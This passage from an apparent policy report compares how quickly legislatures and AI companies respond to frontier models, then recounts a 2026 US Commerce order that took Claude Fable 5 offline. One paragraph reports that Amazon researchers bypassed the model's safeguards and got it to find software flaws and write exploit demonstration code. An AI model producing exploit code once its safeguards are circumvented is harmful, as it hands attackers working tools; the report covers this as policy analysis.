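The figure for the AI Act overstates how slowly European legislators reacted to frontier models. The original bill had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament adopted its version of such rules in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, and the rules began to apply 26 months later. Legislators also gave companies time to prepare, setting the start of enforcement against these models two years after the Act entered into force. New York allowed preparation time too. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and more than half of the Act's 22 months falls after the signing.

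The 12-month figure for SB 53, by contrast, understates the response time, because the bill followed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 gives 23 months.

At the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated for recent models, time horizons would grow about 34-fold over the RAISE Act's 22 months and by about a quarter in the six weeks between Anthropic's two latest versions.

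Companies amend their rules much faster than they rewrite them. Anthropic's small changes took weeks, but its complete rewrite took about as long as SB 53, and OpenAI went 16 months between the first two versions of its framework. The Code of Practice shows that public bodies can also write detailed rules in less than a year, although the drafters missed their legal deadline by almost ten weeks and finished only 23 days before the duties began to apply.

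The quickest law in the table, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, postponed other rules. The Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The amendment took effect six days before that and moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a reasonable ground for delay. The amendment did not change the timetable for enforcing the rules on frontier models, and it added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. The legislature loosened these rules in eight months, so it could tighten rules as quickly if enough members wanted to.

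The table covers too few measures to predict how long the next one will take, and it includes only those that succeeded. Including the federal bills that stalled in the US Senate would make legislatures look even slower, and nobody knows how many changes companies considered and dropped.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The fastest government action of 2026 took effect in less than five hours. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received a US Commerce Department order restricting both models (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Simon Willison, a programmer who ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop working, lost access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026).

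The government required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use either model. It did not order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

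The evidence looks weak in hindsight. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials reversed that approval within three days.

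Commerce allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The order therefore got results within three weeks, but it left Anthropic's customers without its best public model for 18 days and would have hindered attackers very little if other models could already do the same things.

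The government could act so quickly because it relied on an export control law from 2018. It is doubtful whether that law covered the case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. On June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, questioned what the order meant for the rest of the industry. The controls ended before any court or new law settled the legal question.

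The order may also have influenced companies it didn't name. On June 26, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Mayer Brown describes the process for such requests as voluntary, but the developer had just seen a competitor's model go offline, which gave it a strong reason to agree.

This response came before anyone had reported harm, unlike the responses to the Hugging Face breach. Supporters of standing powers want governments to be able to act that early. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and it gave the company so little evidence that outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about security or politics. Stating the evidence in the order would have taken officials little extra time and would have let independent experts start checking it that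 weekend.
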